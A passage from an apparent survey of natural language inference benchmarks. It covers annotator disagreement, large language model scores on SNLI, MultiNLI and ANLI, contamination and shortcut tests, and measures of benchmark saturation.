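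SNLI's premises are photo captions, so researchers can also test the effect of context by showing annotators the photo. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five annotators judge 225 hypotheses against the caption and later against the photo. The photo changed the majority label on 51% of the items, so it clearly contained relevant information. But disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was not statistically significant. Most annotators evidently did not think they were guessing even when they split three to two, since they still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed.

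### A hundred labels per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development items. It also covers 1,532 items from αNLI, a test in which people choose the likelier of two explanations for a pair of events.

The team chose only SNLI and MultiNLI items on which exactly three of the five original labels matched the gold label, so they are not a random sample. Entropy is 0 when everybody gives an item the same label and rises as the votes spread out. The new labels had an average entropy of 0.80 on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, compared with 0.31 in a pilot with 100 SNLI items on which all five original labels had agreed. To keep out careless workers, the team mixed in items with near-unanimous answers and blocked anyone who got fewer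 than 75% of them right.

The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original annotators chose entailment by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, since she may not be playing anything. The new annotators remained divided on other pairs, including one where they split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

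This number of changes is about what one would expect from three-to-two votes. If a majority share p of people favour one of two labels, the chance that it wins three votes to two is proportional to p³(1 − p)², and the chance that it loses two to three is proportional to p²(1 − p)³. Given a three-to-two split, the probability that the winning label is the one most people prefer is therefore p. When 70% of people favour neutral, such a vote produces the wrong majority 30% of the time.

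The changed labels amount to 3.8% of SNLI's full development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. A model that always gave the 100-person majority label would therefore score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI, and slightly less if relabelling the remaining items changed any of their labels. RoBERTa was still below these ceilings, with error rates of about 7% and 9%. By the old labels, it missed 25% of the SNLI items in ChaosNLI and 33% of the MultiNLI ones. These items, which had divided the original annotators, made up roughly 16% of the full sets but a little under 60% of RoBERTa's errors.

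Nie and colleagues also sorted the ChaosNLI items by how much the 100 annotators agreed. Model accuracy was about 90% on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least. They questioned whether it was worth comparing models on the disputed items.

Disputed items are hard to identify without asking people. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged negation, quantifiers and similar features in ChaosNLI and found that they explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Some divisive pairs look simple. For the premise that tourist offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis that some are very unhelpful, 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

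### Separating mistakes from different readings

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examined whether annotators in the minority had misread an item or had a good reason for their answer, which a vote count does not show. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items, drawn at random from ChaosNLI, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for an item, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

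In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only a minimum price. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations. That left neutral as the only remaining label, although two other annotators had found the explanation for contradiction reasonable.

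By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the items (15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69 instead. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so careful review removed much of the disagreement but not all.

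Rare labels were often valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI were errors. The 100 labels that the other annotators had accepted least often included 47 errors, and GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46 with its top 100. Over the whole ranking, though, GPT-4 was clearly worse than the annotators at placing errors above valid labels.

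### Six base models on five datasets

By 2024, developers of large language models rarely reported NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues tested whether the old datasets could still be used to distinguish such models. They used three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models, the smallest with 7 billion. All six were base models, which had been pre-trained but not further trained to follow instructions. The team presented each item as a multiple-choice question and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

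The datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, αNLI and the third round of ANLI. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on all of them except αNLI. A single example helped a lot, and more than three or four made little further difference. Some of this gain probably came from learning the answer format and the datasets' loose standard of entailment, which pretraining wouldn't be expected to teach.

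When given examples, the best models scored 80% to 90% on some datasets, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on every dataset except αNLI, where Llama's scores levelled off at around 85% with the 70-billion-parameter model. Disagreement over labels cannot explain the 70% limit on ANLI, because a fine-tuned T5-3B had already scored 74.8% on the same round's test set after learning to write explanations.

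The team also looked for contamination. They searched a training corpus for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) from the test items, then compared a model's score on the full test with its score on items that had little or no overlap. The difference was close to zero. This is only indirect evidence about the six models, because the team checked two other models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that they had trained themselves. The smaller one never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no inflated score there to detect. Almost every ANLI item overlapped with the corpus to some extent, probably because its premises come from public texts, which left few clean items.

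### Forty errors and a change of labels

Madaan and colleagues then read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong, and judged all of them open to interpretation. In one, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The gold label is contradiction, and 69 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators agreed, presumably because they took the speaker to be warning against annexation. The other 31 chose neutral, as the model did. On their reading, the speaker says how Cubans would react but not whether annexation is a good idea.

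This is good evidence that few of the model's errors were plain mistakes, but if the 40 items were a random sample of its errors, up to about 7% could still be. The team also did not report how many of the model's correct answers were equally open to interpretation, though at least one was. Its premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and its hypothesis is that this is how things are and "there are no apologies about it". The model answered contradiction, which matched the gold label, but only 40 people chose that label, while 48 chose entailment.

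Five of the six models scored higher on the MultiNLI subset when the majority answer of 100 people replaced each original label. The table compares the largest Llama model with RoBERTa and with a second group of 100 people. Nie and colleagues scored that group's majority answers on 200 items from each subset.

| | SNLI subset, original labels | SNLI subset, 100-person majority | MultiNLI subset, original labels | MultiNLI subset, 100-person majority |
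|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 44.7% | 53.7% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Second group of 100 people | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

Both models scored about level with people on the original MultiNLI labels, which seemed to leave no room for improvement. The new labels revealed a real difference, with people scoring 16 points higher than the Llama model and more than 22 points higher than RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score fell when the labels changed, possibly because it had learned from training labels that mostly record what the writer intended, and the writer also had one of the five votes on each original gold label.

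### Comparing whole distributions

On the Cuba pair, accuracy gives full credit for contradiction and none for neutral, although almost a third of people chose neutral. A finer measure compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this by asking how far each of the two distributions is from their average. If p is the human distribution, q the model's and m = (p + q)/2, then

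JSD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. The table shows the result for two invented models on the Cuba pair.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Matches gold label | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 31% | 69% | – | – |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | yes | 0.18 |
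| Model B | 0% | 55% | 45% | no | 0.04 |

Model A is marked correct for predicting one answer with certainty, even though people disagree about the answer and the probabilities from Model B, which is marked incorrect, are much closer to their judgments.

Nie and colleagues reported the square root of this quantity. By that measure, two groups of 100 people differed by only 0.06 on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MultiNLI items. Nine fine-tuned encoders differed from people by 0.22 to 0.24 on SNLI and by 0.31 to 0.32 on MultiNLI. Giving every label the same probability did slightly better on MultiNLI, at 0.30, and the larger encoders were no closer to people there than the smaller versions.

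The base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did better. On MultiNLI, all six came closer to the human label distribution than assigning equal probability to each label would. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, but they remained much further from people than people were from one another. Fine-tuning may explain some of the contrast, since training on single labels rewards a model for being certain.

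Reasoning affects the two measures differently. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the answers of seven open models before and after they wrote out their reasoning. On the MultiNLI items, accuracy fell for five of the seven, but divergence from people's answers also fell for six, meaning they moved closer to human judgments. The team then gave each model the others' reasoning. The choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence, most of which depended on which model read the text. Reasoning largely determined a model's top answer but had little influence on how it spread the remaining probability.

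A low divergence is also ambiguous, because a model's probabilities may reflect its own uncertainty rather than disagreement among annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski noticed that BERT spread its probability over several labels on nearly every RTE-2 pair but was typically confident on SNLI, whether or not people disagreed about the pair.

### Noise to remove, or the thing to predict

Dataset builders have mostly treated disagreement as noise. The RTE organisers discarded disputed pairs, and SuperGLUE's makers kept only the CommitmentBank items with high agreement. Having a single correct label per item keeps scoring simple, and the errors found in VariErr show that some disagreement is indeed noise. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses. They had lexicographers correct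 a test on which the best models now score about 95%, and concluded that mistakes in the labels had been deciding the rankings.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued instead that a model should have to predict the full distribution of human judgements. NLI informally defines entailment by what people would infer, and people infer different things from some pairs. If a model reports the split, the people building each application can decide how to handle it. Discarding disputed pairs also removes an ordinary part of language from the test.

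Training or testing models to predict label distributions requires many labels per item, which are expensive, and some of those labels are mistakes. The ChaosNLI team paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels cost up to $5 per item, about ten times the price of a checked SNLI example. Even workers who passed the team's checks got only about 92% of the near-unanimous items right, so the seven votes for entailment on the headphones pair may all be mistakes that a model should not have to predict. But mistakes at that rate could not produce the 31 neutral votes on the Cuba pair.

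Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, proposed a way to choose between the two approaches. A single label is defensible if people disagree mainly because some items are hard for everyone, but a distribution is better if they disagree because each person has a consistent way of reading. Their reanalysis of VariErr supported distributions, since annotators differed consistently in how readily they accepted explanations, and some pairs of annotators were more inclined than others to accept each other's. But items varied almost as much as annotators did (variances of 0.94 and 1.16), and four annotators are too few to estimate how much people in general vary. NLI data seems to contain both kinds of disagreement, which is a reason to correct the label on the headphones pair and to keep both readings of the Cuba pair.

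## 2020 to 2026: large language models on the old benchmarks

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on Adversarial NLI in 2020, within a year of the dataset's release. The team put 50 labelled pairs in the prompt and asked for the label of one more, without fine-tuning the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports scores of 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test sets of the three rounds, where guessing gives 33.3%. A guesser's score on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the second-round result was no better than guessing and the first-round result only slightly better. The third-round score was clearly above chance, almost half of the way from chance to the 48.3% scored by the best fine-tuned model of the time. Seven smaller versions of GPT-3 stayed at about 33%.

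GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE were uneven. With 32 examples, it scored 69.0% on RTE, slightly below a fine-tuned BERT, but 92.0% on a task about causes and effects, within three points of the best fine-tuned system. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and rephrasing the prompt didn't help. The team suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences, which would also explain its NLI scores.

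### ANLI scores after GPT-3

Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 scored far above GPT-3 with a single example in the prompt. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists their results beside those of Falcon-180B, an openly released model from Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one ANLI score per model, with seven examples in the prompt, and doesn't specify which round. The other averages in the table weight the three rounds equally.

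| Model | Type | Examples in prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | fine-tuned encoder | – | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | pre-trained | 50 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| PaLM (2022) | pre-trained | 1 | 52.6% | 48.7% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| PaLM 2, medium (2023) | pre-trained | 1 | 58.1% | 49.5% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PaLM 2, large (2023) | pre-trained | 1 | 73.1% | 63.4% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
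| Falcon-180B (2023) | pre-trained | 1 | 60.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | chat model | 7 | – | – | – | 58.1% |
| Phi-3-small, 7B (2024) | chat model | 7 | – | – | – | 58.1% |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B (2024) | chat model | 7 | – | – | – | 55.8% |

The large PaLM 2 nearly matched RoBERTa on the first round of ANLI and beat it by 14 points on the second and 23 on the third, although RoBERTa had been trained on ANLI. The comparison overstates PaLM 2's advantage, because workers had written the later rounds to make RoBERTa answer incorrectly.

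The most recent scores come from Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight language models for *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* in November 2026. They gave the models no examples and asked for a one-word answer on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Average accuracy over the three ANLI rounds ranged from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B, a small pre-trained model, to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, came second at 75.2%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a similar score for Jev, 73.9% on 3,200 ANLI items.

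Nobody appears to have published ANLI scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026, so the scores in the 70s do not establish an upper limit on what current models can do.

Models have less room to improve on the older datasets. Given no examples, three of the open models scored about 89% on MultiNLI, roughly the same as individual annotators, who matched its gold labels 88.7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B scored 91.3% on RTE, where people had scored 93.6%. RTE's development set has only 277 pairs, so the 2.3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

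### Why developers stopped reporting NLI

The GPT-3 paper reported scores for all three rounds of ANLI, as well as for RTE and CommitmentBank. The PaLM 2 paper reported ANLI results for PaLM and PaLM 2, the Falcon report reproduced those results to compare with its own, and the Phi-3 report gave ANLI results for nine models. Madaan and colleagues were therefore wrong when they wrote in 2024 that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper included an NLI score, and that the score covered only one part of ANLI.

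They were right about the trend, however. A later table in the same Phi-3 report, covering the newer Phi-3.5 models, leaves out ANLI. Saturation can't be the reason, because ANLI scores in the earlier table ranged from only 42.5% to 58.1%, and the newer table kept HellaSwag and PIQA, on which GPT-4o-mini scored 87% and 89%.

None of these reports explains why NLI disappeared, but they suggest likely causes. Google largely copied GPT-3's task list for PaLM, and the Falcon team used the same list to compare its model with Google's. ANLI stayed in release papers as long as developers copied that list. By 2023 developers were choosing their own tests. The Phi-3.5 table added harder exam questions, tests in several languages and tests on long documents.

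ANLI was also awkward for developers to use. Small models score near chance, so developers cannot use it to tell whether a small change to one has helped. The Falcon team found that ANLI scores tended to rise in steps during training, whereas HellaSwag scores rose smoothly. The Phi-3 model with 14 billion parameters scored two points below the one with 7 billion, although the larger model did better on most other tests. That gap could be sampling error.

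A large language model's score also depends on the prompt. The Falcon report notes that most common tasks predate prompting and so have no standard wording, and that most papers don't publish the wording they used. It found ANLI "very sensitive" to the format. A fine-tuned encoder avoids this problem because it learns the format and the labels from thousands of examples.

Some researchers still use ANLI to test small models. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the second round among its tests. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter model that had scored at chance on SNLI and ANLI, replacing each sentence with a graph of the simple statements it contains. Training on SNLI brought the model to about 89% on SNLI but left it at or below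 chance on ANLI. Further training on ANLI raised its scores on the three rounds to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%, but lowered its SNLI accuracy to 78.2%. Its scores on the last two ANLI rounds are about the same as RoBERTa's in 2019.

### Reading without nouns

Another way to look for shortcuts is to damage the text until a person could no longer work out the answer, then check whether a model still gets it right. In 2021, two groups, one studying NLI and the other GLUE, reported that fine-tuned models often gave the same answers after the words in a sentence were shuffled. Koustuv Sinha and colleagues also pre-trained a model on shuffled text and found that it did almost as well on later tasks as a model pre-trained on ordinary text.

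In studies published in 2021 and 2022, Talman and other colleagues removed whole classes of words. RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, scored 87.9% on MultiNLI and 72.8% on the same pairs with every noun deleted. When the team deleted the nouns from the training data instead, the model scored 85.6% on intact pairs. The method does detect dependence on word order where it exists. RoBERTa-base's score on GLUE's grammar task, where word order largely determines the answer, fell from 58.8 to 1.7 in a later repetition with shuffled sentences.

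Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied these tests to language models. To compare systems that start from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps:

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c),

where s is the score and c is the score expected from guessing. On MultiNLI, c is 33.3%. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact pairs in their own run, or 54.5 points above chance. Without nouns it scored 72.8%, or 39.5 points above chance, so it kept 39.5/54.5, or 72%. For ANLI they used the larger RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues had released, which averaged 56.1%, or 22.8 points above chance. It kept 24% of that, about 5.5 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 39%.

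| System | MultiNLI, intact | Kept without nouns | Kept when shuffled | ANLI, intact | Kept without nouns | Kept when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | – | 56.1% | 24% | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 52% | 61.6% | 19% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 52% | 51.4% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 46% | 75.2% | 29% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 46% | 71.4% | 26% | 26% |
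| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 42% | 57.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 32% | 55.6% | 25% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | – | 63.6% | 23% | – |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | – | 77.9% | 38% | – |

With nouns removed, every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models kept similar shares even though the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI.

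The formula exaggerates the contrast for systems that do poorly on ANLI to begin with. In plain accuracy, RoBERTa lost 15 points on MultiNLI and about 17 on ANLI, where its accuracy started lower. But this can't explain the whole contrast, because Qwen3.8-27B does well on both intact datasets and still lost about 20 points on MultiNLI and 30 on ANLI.

The subject matter of the texts may also explain part of the difference. ANLI's premises are mostly encyclopaedia passages full of names and dates. Deleting numerals reduced the open models' above-chance performance by at most 4% on MultiNLI but by about 30% on ANLI, which fits Williams and colleagues' finding that many ANLI pairs depend on numbers. Deleting nouns could likewise reduce performance more on a passage about a named person than on an ordinary sentence, whether or not the dataset contains shortcuts.

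When the text was damaged, some models also tended to give the same answer repeatedly. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs and, by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had a model's score for each possible answer, they corrected for this tendency by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest. The correction uses no gold labels, and with it DeepSeek kept 49%. They had no such scores for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so the figures for those two may be too low.

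### Looking for memorised items

MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so models may have seen its pairs in pre-training and may recognise them even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of contamination in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model was right for 29% of MultiNLI items and 27% to 34% of items in the ANLI rounds, once they had excluded words that it could copy from the other sentence.
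- They measured how predictable each item's least likely words were to a model, since familiar text should contain fewer surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar. Qwen3.8-27B did not show this pattern.
- They searched OLMo's public pre-training data for runs of 13 words or word parts from each item. The data contained text from 72% and 71% of premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but from only 21% of MultiNLI premises. Among hypotheses long enough to search for, at most about 4% turned up in any of these datasets.

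A matching premise usually means only that the training data included the Wikipedia article from which ANLI took it. Contamination would also require the hypothesis, and probably the label, to be in the data. The text search is therefore better evidence that the model was trained on ANLI's sources than that it was trained on ANLI itself.

They then tested whether models did better on damaged items whose premises were in the training data. They made 80 comparisons across four open models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Seven differences were significant at the 5% level, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. Madaan and colleagues, who trained their own models, had also found no benefit from overlap.

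These checks could miss a lot of contamination. The search could find only exact copies, and it covered the pre-training data of OLMo 2 because OLMo 3 had no index yet. Nobody outside the companies can search the other models' training data. A model could also learn MultiNLI's cues from the benchmark's training pairs without memorising any test item, and contamination would then be the source of the shortcut.

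### Cues in the hypothesis

If shortcuts explain the results, deleting nouns should reduce accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only model can solve. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis sorted items into easy and hard with a simple hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. The classifier labelled 54.3% of MultiNLI items correctly and 42% to 43% in each round of ANLI.

On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, though Qwen's gap was narrower. But when only nouns and verbs were kept, all three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words such as "no" and "not", which are among MultiNLI's strongest cues for contradiction.

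The reversal is good evidence that these three models use cues in the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that all the cues are function words. Keeping only nouns and verbs also removes adjectives, which are common in neutral hypotheses, and other adverbs. When adjectives and adverbs stayed in, the open models kept 68% to 77% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, compared with 30% to 38% when they were removed.

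The other five models did not fit the pattern well. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were missing, the opposite of what the shortcut explanation predicts. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

### Items that no model had seen

New pairs give a more direct test, because no model can have memorised them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote one set of hypotheses using MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and another using instructions that ruled out well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the team kept only those whose labels all matched the intended one. That left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 in the style that excluded the cues. Another 52 pairs matched sentences from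 the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles, bringing the total to 368.

| Across the language models | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98% to 100% | 93% to 98% |
| Kept without nouns | 50% to 75% | 37% to 57% |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs | 42% to 59% | 62% to 74% |

With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less of it on the MultiNLI-style pairs. Memorisation can't explain either result. GPT-4o and the other hosted models showed the same pattern, although they had shown no consistent sign of using cues on MultiNLI itself.

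All eight models scored at least 93% on the intact pairs without cues, so they can make such inferences when the familiar shortcuts are missing. A model that uses a cue when one is available may not need it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the damaged-text results reveal more about a benchmark than about the models tested on it.

However, the new pairs are probably easier than MultiNLI's. The team removed any pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label, whereas MultiNLI kept pairs that split its annotators three to two. Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The MultiNLI-style pairs also had stronger artefacts than the originals, as the hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% for MultiNLI. This fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models repeat the crowdworkers'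 formulas more often than people do. All eight models answered the same few hundred pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate tests.

A model can also do well on damaged text because it already knows the answer. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. A classifier that saw only its yes-or-no questions did no better than the majority-class baseline, but five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on these questions without the evidence, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Something similar may happen on ANLI, where many hypotheses concern facts that are on Wikipedia. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 26% on MultiNLI.

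### The model that reasons first

When nouns were removed, Grok 4.7 was the only system that kept about as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). It was also the only language model to score higher on intact ANLI than on intact MultiNLI. Reasoning may help with ANLI's dates and names, but on MultiNLI it may lead a model to apply a stricter standard than the annotators did. Reasoning also lowered most models' accuracy on the disputed MultiNLI items that Chen, Hull and colleagues used.

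This result comes from one model, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested on only the first 400 items of each task. A score of 71.8% on 400 items has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. On the new pairs, Grok followed the same pattern as the others, keeping 50% in MultiNLI's style and 42% without the cues. It is still unclear whether reasoning models in general differ from the rest.

### What an ANLI score in the 70s can mean

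A model that scores 75% on ANLI probably gets some items wrong because they are hard for it, not because they are mislabeled. Scores still rise with model size, by 14 points on average from the medium to the large PaLM 2 and by 10 from the smaller to the larger OLMo 3. If bad labels caused most of the errors, larger models would have gained much less.

Wrong labels can account for only a small part of a model's errors. Williams and colleagues' linguist rejected the gold labels of 2% to 3% of pairs, and even if a model missed all of those pairs, they would make up about a tenth of its errors. Labels that depend on a convention, such as reading "some" as "not all", are harder to count. ChaosNLI, which collected labels from 100 people for each pair, doesn't cover ANLI, so there is no comparable estimate of how often readers would disagree about ANLI pairs.

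The effect of the prompt varies a lot between experiments. Five examples raised OLMo 3 32B's scores on the three rounds by between one and four points. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), the wording of the instructions hardly mattered for the 3-billion-parameter T0 model. With 512 examples from the first round, its median score was 51.4% with sensible instructions and 50.8% with irrelevant ones. With 32 examples, it scored about 36% with either kind.

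Larger effects are possible when the prompt supplies information or lets the model reason. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, looked up how the words of the premise and hypothesis are related, for example that a dog is an animal but not a cat, and added this to the prompt, which raised NLI accuracy by more than 10% for some models. Kavumba and colleagues' T5-3B gained about 12 points on ANLI when it learned to write an explanation with each label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a single prompt per task and asked for one-word answers, so their scores may understate what the models can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 57.7% is particularly doubtful because the model gave the same label to 52% of MultiNLI's intact pairs, when an even split would give each label a third.

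A score in the 70s probably reflects some real difficulty, some disputed conventions and an unknown number of points lost because of the prompt. Researchers could narrow this down by trying several prompts on the same model and having a group of people relabel the items it still misses. Madaan and colleagues read a sample of one model's MultiNLI errors, but nobody seems to have published a similar check of a leading model's ANLI errors.

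## 2021 to 2026: measuring saturation across many benchmarks

NLI researchers spent about 15 years replacing one dataset with another. Some of the reasons were specific to NLI, such as the formulas that crowdworkers used to write contradictions. To find out how common saturation is elsewhere, researchers have compared large numbers of benchmarks from many tasks.

### Three kinds of curve

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from Papers With Code, a website that recorded benchmark scores. Of these benchmarks, 654 had at least five successive record scores spread over at least a year. A program sorted the curves of these records by shape. There were 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use several measures. The last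 column of the table adds a similar case from NLI.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share | Similar case in NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | SNLI, from 78% in 2015 to over 92% in 2019 |
| Early rise, then almost flat | 378 | 35% | SuperGLUE, at about 89 within months and 91.3 three years later |
| Flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% | WNLI, at 65.1% for a year and then 89.0% |

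A flat curve can mean that scores have reached the ceiling, that nobody knows how to do better, or that researchers have lost interest. The shapes alone don't distinguish these cases. Ott and colleagues compared gains across benchmarks by expressing each one as a share of the total improvement so far:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A),

where Rᵢ is the i-th record, A the first result and M the best. If the records on a benchmark run from 70% to 90%, a rise from 80% to 85% counts as 25%. This puts very different measures on one scale, but a benchmark stuck at 60% then looks the same as one stuck at 99%.

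Missing data can also make a curve look flat. The team checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, and found that 14 reported a record missing from Papers With Code. From this, they estimated that the website held about a third of all records. Because the estimate rests on only 14 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a little over half.

The team also found that researchers created many new language benchmarks between 2015 and 2018, and that from 2019 models stopped setting records on a large number of them. Most of the new language benchmarks in 2020 tested inference and reasoning, probably because models had become good at simpler tasks. But disuse was more common than saturation. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had hardly been used.

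Ott and colleagues suggested that benchmarks would last longer if they combined several kinds of task. GLUE and SuperGLUE had done that, and models still passed their human baselines in under two years. They also mentioned benchmarks that people keep updating with the help of models, as on Dynabench, but doubted whether this is practical enough to become common.

### An index built from the top five scores

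Akhtar and colleagues studied fewer benchmarks in more detail. They began with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major developers, kept those in regular use with a public leaderboard, and added others to cover more languages and formats. This gave 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they calculated how far apart the best and fifth-best models were, relative to the uncertainty in their scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

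where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of test items. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²).

The saturation measure is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The paper calls saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

If the best model scores 90% on a 1,200-item test and the fifth-best scores 89%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1879/√1,200), or 7.4 percentage points. R is then 1/7.4, or 0.14, and S is about 0.98. If the fifth-best model scores 78% instead, R is 1.38 and S is about 0.15.

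This formula for the standard error uses the square root of n, while the ordinary one uses n itself, so a test of 1,200 items counts as if it had 35. With the full 1,200, the standard error in the first case falls to 1.25 points and the index falls from 0.98 to about 0.53, which is only moderate saturation.

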